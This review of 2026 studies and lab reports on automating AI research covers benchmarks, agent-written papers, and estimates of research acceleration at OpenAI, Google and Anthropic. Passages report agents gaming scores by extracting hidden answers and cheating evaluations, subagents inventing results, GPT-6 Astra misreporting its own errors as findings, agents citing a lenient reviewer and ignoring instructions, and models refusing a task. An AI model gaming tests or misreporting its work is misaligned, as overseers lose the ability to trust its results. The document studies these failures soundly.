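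Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had 12 flags in 84 runs, more than any other agent. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results only weakly support this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, averaging 21.6%, and had no flags.

### Training a strong model with a weaker model's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labels the training data and a stronger model learns from those imperfect labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

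PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and S is its accuracy after training with the weak model's help. For example, if W were 60%, C were 80% and S were 75%, the PGR would be 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

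Each agent had its own workspace, but they shared code and posted their findings in a common forum. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached nearly three times the human score. A fixed sequence of steps also limited their progress, because it made them run full experiments before trying ideas in small ones. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, discarded half of the training data. It used the strong model to find similar examples and kept mainly those whose labels agreed.

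The comparison with people is somewhat uneven. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing their methods on the test data. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to other subjects, changing only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse.

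The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The technical report by Wen and colleagues gives this method's earlier score as 0.78, which was not the agents' best, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes it as their most effective method. The trial therefore doesn't show how the best method would do at that scale. The method depends on the strong model's first guesses, and on the new data these were too uncertain to correct the weak model's labels. The researchers think a better way of asking for those guesses might have helped.

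The agents also found shortcuts that the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best, or used small changes in the score to work out some of the hidden answers. Anthropic says the team caught and disqualified such entries. Limiting the number of submissions hardly helped, because agents used the ones they had more carefully.

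### Hidden scores and broader tests

Even without deliberate cheating, an agent that searches for longer can end up with a worse model. It judges its attempts by a validation score, and the one that scores best may do poorly on the final test. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on Kaggle contests in which choosing entries by their true test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

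To close this gap, they divided the labelled data for each contest into three parts. The agents trained on 80% of it. A separate program scored their attempts on another 10%, without showing them the answers, and used the last 10% only to pick the final entry. Across 30 contests, the agents kept improving, beating an average of 81.5% of the other entrants after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. The researchers conclude that the decline in earlier studies came from noisy scoring, as in round 4 of the Autoresearch example, rather than from agents memorizing the data.

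This makes the score more trustworthy for one contest, but the hidden answers still come from the same source as the training data. Wen and colleagues found that such a test can miss shortcuts. Some of the agents' tricks in mathematics and coding also worked on the harder test problems, because those problems had the same quirks. They recommend having agents develop methods on several datasets, then testing those methods on entirely new ones.

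Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed part of this advice in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents developed training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one dataset. The strongest methods greatly reduced their target behaviours, and the best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic cautions that even broad safety tests are only a proxy for how a model behaves in the real world. The team also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

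## Agents given researchers' own unanswered questions

The agents in those experiments always had a score to improve, chosen by people. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed that score. They obtained the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS but not yet public. They gave each question to an agent, and the papers' authors graded the result as if they were reviewing for the conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the problem, while an ordinary conference reviewer may know little about it.

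### Two questions, six days and $3,000

One question came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Language models often behave as if they had a stable personality, or persona. The institute's researchers wanted to know whether they could split a persona into separate traits, measure each trait, and control it by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

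The other question came from the University of Toronto and concerned TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN reads examples with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows without further training. If the new rows come from a different population, its accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm had to work before anyone knew the right answers, and it had to use a property specific to this type of network.

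Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running on OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different developers. It had a $3,000 budget for model use, separate credit for GPUs (the processors that train neural networks), its own computer and access to the open web. It could delegate work to subagents, including one that was given only the finished paper and reviewed it on the NeurIPS form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewers, including the Stanford tool. The human authors helped set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches.

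Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a rewrite because the papers were almost unreadable. They also added a day to the original five because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated a weak reject, along with a list of what they would do with more time.

### The authors' verdicts

David Africa reviewed the paper on personas, and Viet Nguyen reviewed the one on TabPFN. On the NeurIPS scale, an overall score of 1 is a strong reject and a score of 6 is a strong accept.

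| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The Personas agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and trained models on text typical of each. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list typical of that trait. Africa objected that this could be circular, because a model trained on cheerful vocabulary will do well on a count of cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed. The paper also conceded that, in a fair comparison, its method worked no better than an existing one, which left the method's purpose unclear.

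The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the network, found that none beat simpler alarms, and concluded that no internal signal would. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead proposed an alarm that used only the network's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen thought the alarm was either identical to one published method or part of another.

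Both reviewers were impressed by the literature searches and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of GPU hours of experiments without trouble. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found and fixed the fault. The engineering went better than most collaborators had predicted. In a survey before the runs, nine of 11 expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve.

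### Five failures in the logs

Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five recurring failures. One was poor judgment of what a publishable paper needs. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. A quick test of one gave some positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents also trusted the most lenient AI reviewer available, the Stanford tool. It recommended accepting early drafts while the other AI reviewers were far more critical, and both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

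Over about 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen made later. The agents responded by adding checks and caveats and claiming less, but they did not find a better way to pose the question. By the end, the Personas paper contained what its AI reviewer called "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

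The agents also tended not to start again. The TabPFN agent considered and discarded six approaches within 14 hours. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but it never resumed its search for a working alarm and instead wrote a paper on why such alarms fail. The instructions required a paper and ruled out giving up, which may have pushed the agent towards a negative result.

Neither agent made good use of its budget, although each could check its time and money at any moment. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they were trained on text about people, who work far more slowly.

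Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions as the days passed. They acknowledged the rules on how long to explore and later ignored them. Each had credit for one review from refine.ink, the strongest of the outside tools, but only one used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The logs did not show the dishonesty that reviewers had found in many of the 117 papers by commercial agents. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught every case.

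### How far two rejections go

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. In the survey, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that was right, both papers would fail about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). Even an agent that succeeded three times out of four would fail twice in one pair of attempts out of 16. The logs are more informative, because the same faults appeared in two pilot runs and, for the most part, with a different model.

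For that last test, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to find out whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. The new agent found a real dataset in which the population had changed, a clear improvement on the first run. But its experiments were again too small, it contributed nothing new, and the figures in its draft were badly formatted. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending too fast. The scaffold restarted it whenever it stopped early, and it used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the budget before it began to test its best idea on a larger scale.

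Bias among the graders is harder to rule out. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave that comment out of a real review. Some of the team's leading members are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team discloses this and has published both reviews so that others can judge them. Several of the objections don't depend on preference, since any reader can check whether a measure is circular or count the pages. The agents' AI reviewer raised similar objections, but it rejected every draft it saw, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good paper.

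The design also lacks a human comparison. The original authors had months and far more computing power, and no researcher tried to answer either question alone in six days. The grades therefore show that the agents fell short of a leading conference's standard, but not how the agents compare with a person given the same time and money.

### Judgment measured in GPU hours

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave people and models the same limits, and the best model they tested outperformed the people. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal tests only the last two skills. Its eight unpublished tasks include selecting training text and making a model resist hostile prompts.

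Jaffe and Sherburn separate judgment from programming skill by splitting the work between the model under test and a fixed coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The model describes an experiment in words, and the agent writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, and reports back. The model then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the model has used 40 GPU hours or 120 hours have passed. The model sees a validation score after each attempt, and a hidden test set determines the final result.

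Twenty-four experts, at least two per task, worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. All had recent research experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They first spent four to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, is a ratio of GPU hours:

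multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed, to reach the same score

Two runs rarely end on the same score, so the comparison uses the time each run took to reach the weaker run's final score. The weaker run counts as taking its full 40-hour budget. The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's. If the expert finishes on 1.0 and the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes another task on 0.6 and the expert passed 0.6 after ten hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine these ratios with a geometric mean, which here gives √(2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.71.

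The ratio doesn't reflect any progress a model makes after passing the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and convert the result into a multiple of the experts' efficiency. If Opus 5 were 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, a model twice as efficient as Opus 5 would score 2.4.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
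| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

The intervals are wide because a model may do very well on one task and badly on the next. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks, so their figures come from the other seven. The comparison favours people in one respect, because each model's figure averages six runs per task, while the expert baseline uses the best human attempt. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

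Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Most of the recent progress has therefore come from reaching good results sooner rather than reaching better ones.

The transcripts show a weakness in Fable 5.1's experimental method that the multiplier does not measure. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied from run to run, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

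### Predicting results before running the experiment

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to use GPU hours running it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on 1,173 experiments from their own runs. They showed each model the earlier experiments in a run, with their scores, and asked it to predict the next score. They divided its error by the typical change from one score to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation in training keeps the error from falling below about 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures.

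Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave models less history to work from. They had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight old Kaggle contests. Five models then predicted the effect of each change from a description and the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the real effects, where 1 would mean perfect correlation. Such predictions could save a good deal of computing time. Under a simple statistical model, an agent that always ran the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get √0.49, or 70%, of the gain available from the best idea.

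All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a gain of about 1.2. An agent that does this could pass over an unusual idea that would have worked. The accuracy figures may also overstate how well the models would do in practice, because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. Agents usually choose among ideas that all aim to help, and these are probably harder to tell apart than good ideas and bad ones.

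Both studies compare predictions with measured results. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark instead has models choose between two proposals for AI safety research, and compares their choices with those of experienced researchers. It contains 92 pairs of proposals. Other researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time, and models do so less often. A proposal that experts prefer can still fail, so TASTE measures agreement with professional opinion rather than the ability to predict which research will succeed.

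### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on the work of its own staff. In an October round, six models tried 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that Epoch would also apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work had it come from an employee.

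One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The program ran as GPT-6 Astra had designed it, but GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the results. In general, the models given these tasks did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it included too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart.

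In November, Hong (2026) reported on a further round with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six met the standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

The way Epoch builds the test partly explains the lack of passes. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch retires each task that models master, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready, however much of the staff's work it has taken over. The average scores are a better guide to progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answers no, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, another Epoch test.

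### One model, two verdicts

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both of the papers that Africa and Nguyen rejected. In TasteVal, the same model was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, which is statistically indistinguishable from parity, and almost as efficient (0.80) when it also wrote its own code. Its scaffold and reasoning settings differed between the two studies, but the model's age can't be the main reason one study found near-expert judgment and the other found two clear rejections. The tasks and the grading must explain most of the difference.

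Part of the difference comes from the visible score. In four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the validation data and told the model only that a score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts in the comparison could still see their scores. Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly. The Personas agent had done something similar when it trained on typical vocabulary and then counted typical words.

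Even with the score hidden, someone else had defined the problem, and a good solution did not have to be new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published methods, some modified a published method, and none contained a newly invented component. None of the experts' submissions did either, so TasteVal can't show whether people are better than models at inventing methods. Novelty matters much more in a conference paper, and a lack of it was one of Nguyen's main complaints.

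The grading widened the gap. TasteVal gives credit for every partial improvement, and its experts had the same 40 GPU hours as the models. Africa and Nguyen judged whether a whole paper deserved to be published, and one bad choice of measure or data can make a paper unpublishable even if the agent does the rest well. Epoch's results show how much the form of the grade matters, since the same work can meet 65% of the requirements and still count as a failure.

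Better models may still change this conclusion. Opus 5.5 is about 2.7 times as efficient as Opus 4.8 in TasteVal, but that doesn't guarantee similar progress on open-ended questions. In Epoch's November round, much newer models still fell short of the standard for an employee. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. When they published in August, they were still seeking suitable access to Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They will also need new questions, because the institute's paper on personas is now public and an agent with a web browser could look up the answer.

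## How much AI research the leading laboratories have automated

Most of the researchers who ran these experiments published enough for others to check their agents' work. The companies that build the most capable models use agents for research every day, on a far larger scale, but outsiders mostly see only the statistics that the companies choose to release. Many of these statistics measure how much work agents do, but fewer measure whether better models arrive sooner, which is the goal of automating the research.

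### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

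By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for 3.1 such days, up from less than one before June. That is 24.8 hours, or about what one agent would log if it ran day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total also includes the time agents spend on unsuccessful work, such as chasing the wrong bug.

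OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, using a classification by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and this gives coding more weight because a program can take thousands of tokens, while a decision to abandon a project may fit in one sentence. The tiny share for planning is therefore weak evidence that people make the decisions, although OpenAI also says directly that they do.

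Experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but also that its computing power had grown significantly. More experiments also don't necessarily produce more knowledge. The agent that worked on TabPFN ran hundreds of GPU hours of experiments, and the result was a clear rejection.

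OpenAI's figures on success come closer to measuring useful work. Between January and July, agents succeeded more often at tasks of several levels of difficulty, defined by how long a person would need. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved at least one human intervention. Another AI agent judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed a good deal of open-ended work.

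Some of the more persuasive evidence is anecdotal. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance has dropped this year and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers would be unlikely to stay away if the answers they got from AI agents didn't work.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, from an idea to a finished model. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

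Google's 88% figure and its figure for new code written by AI can both be right, because the 88% measures dependence on people and the other measures authorship. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* traces AI's share of new code across the company from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then 75%. An agent can write every line of a change after an engineer has told it what to do and corrected its first attempt.

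Google's executives have described AI's role in research more enthusiastically than the safety report does. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, according to *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A colleague who leads this work for Gemini said that people doing post-training had begun asking for access to Argon instead of raw chips. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in the five weeks to 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu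 did not claim the process could run on its own.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, agents could be doing a large share of the work while progress continues at its old pace. The interview also covers models released after the October report. Release dates are weak evidence of faster research, though, because a company can make several versions from much the same work and choose when to publish each. Google's explanations also don't fit together well. It first credited Argon's strong score to computing power and organization, then credited self-improvement for a run of models that began with Argon. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

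### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic has committed itself to a threshold with two conditions, which Cotra (2026) sets out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's models must be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same document, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

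METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR also had staff inside the company for 11 weeks, until late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. The measurement they report publicly is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 until then:

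| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The team guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

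AP (2026) described the result as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than what METR measured. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that it may not apply to more complex real-world work.

Readers also can't check the most important part of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment, but it relies on companies for access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's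 work. Even so, METR's assessment is the best evidence from inside any of the three laboratories, because the other figures come from the companies themselves.

Employees' impressions are less reliable. Cotra mentions informal reports by Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. It also noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

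Another Anthropic measure is clearly defined but narrow. The company asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

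### The step that stays slow

A 52-fold gain on one task can go together with a twofold gain overall, because research has other steps. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and agents do 70 hours' worth of it ten times as fast. Those 70 hours shrink to seven, the other 30 stay as they were, and the project takes 37 hours. It runs 100/37 ≈ 2.7 times as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

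where p is the share of the original working time that agents take over and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share automated (p) | s = 10 | s = 100 | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

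With 70% of the work automated, making the agents faster soon saves little more time, because the project would still take 30 hours even if they finished instantly. Raising the automated share from 70% to 90% nearly doubles the project's speed with the same agents. OpenAI similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort. In the example, people's share of the project's hours rises from 30 in 100 to 30 in 37, or 81%.

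None of the laboratories' published figures measures p, the automated share of a whole project. If writing code took up 30% of a project's time before automation, Google's figure of 75% of new code would give p = 0.75 × 0.30 = 22.5%, and with s = 10 the whole project would run only 1.25 times as fast. The formula also assumes that automation creates no new work. If people in the first example needed ten extra hours to check the agents' work, the speed-up would fall from 2.7 to 2.1.

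The formula also leaves out some benefits, because it measures how quickly a team gets through a fixed list of work, and research rarely follows one. Agents let researchers try experiments that nobody would have had time for, and a good experiment may save weeks later.

### Computing power as a second limit

An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run, and training a test model can take a day. A company can run more experiments at once only if it has enough processors.

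Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that treats labour and computing power as two ingredients of progress in software:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the combined research labour of people and AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. If labour grows tenfold and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. A hundredfold increase in labour speeds it up by a factor of about 12.6. Returns to extra labour diminish, but the model puts no upper limit on the speedup, whereas Amdahl's law does.

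The two formulas differ on whether good judgment can replace computing power. In Greenblatt's model it can to some extent, because a better researcher needs fewer experiments. The best model in TasteVal needed fewer GPU hours than the experts, which supports this on a small scale. But a method can work in a small model and fail in a large one, as Anthropic's trial of an agent-made method on Claude Sonnet 4 suggested, so even a good researcher's ideas for the largest models may need large and expensive tests.

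Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, turns the compute limit around. If processors hold research back and progress has doubled anyway, agents must be speeding up the researchers by much more than two. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Models improve through more computing power in training and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two units out of three, the answer is 2.5 times. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses two to three.
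2. Better methods in turn need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but METR's criticism of such surveys makes the agreement weaker evidence. The calculation also depends on the twofold figure, which is itself in doubt. If the true acceleration were 1.4-fold, as METR found when it included all developers, the same calculation would give a much smaller result.

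Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI, concluding that it explains less than half. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and computing power rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but computing power for experiments is a separate quantity. OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher does not settle the question either, because agents and processors increased together.

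If Tadepalli is right, governments could slow the acceleration by limiting the computing power available for research. OpenAI's experience last summer suggests that a narrow limit might have little effect. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra models to more secure environments, after early signs of critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to these models for one kind of training fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss.

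### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A one-time doubling of speed would be important but manageable. The larger question is whether faster research produces models that speed up research again. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needed the same amount of work, the next would take six months, then three, and any number of generations would fit within 24 months. If each needed twice as much work as the last, every one would take 12 months. If each needed three times as much, they would take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress would slow even as the agents improved.

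Some observers see today's AI tools as the start of a feedback loop, while others compare them to the replacement of paper by spreadsheets, and nobody knows which view is right. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a private workshop on automated AI research for researchers, policy experts and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress toward very advanced, highly automated systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

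Participants agreed that AI companies were already using their best models to build the next ones, often before releasing them. One successful researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another participant had used AI to produce about 1,000 practice environments for training future models. Participants also broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration was possible and worth preparing for, partly because it could begin in secret inside a company.

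Toner and colleagues doubt that more data will settle the argument, because the two groups make different assumptions about how research works. The bottleneck formula helps show why. If agents' share of the work rose from 50% to 70%, one side could expect it to reach 100%, and the other could expect the last 20% to remain unautomated for decades. Both would have predicted the same data up to that point. The workshop took place before the 2026 models existed, and METR's later estimate strengthens the case for some acceleration. It is much weaker evidence on whether the gains will compound.

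Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a smaller model might come within a year or two. Much of his evidence comes from benchmarks. On SWE-Bench, a test of real programming problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. The best score for reproducing the results of published papers rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in about 15 months. According to METR, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a human, grew from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

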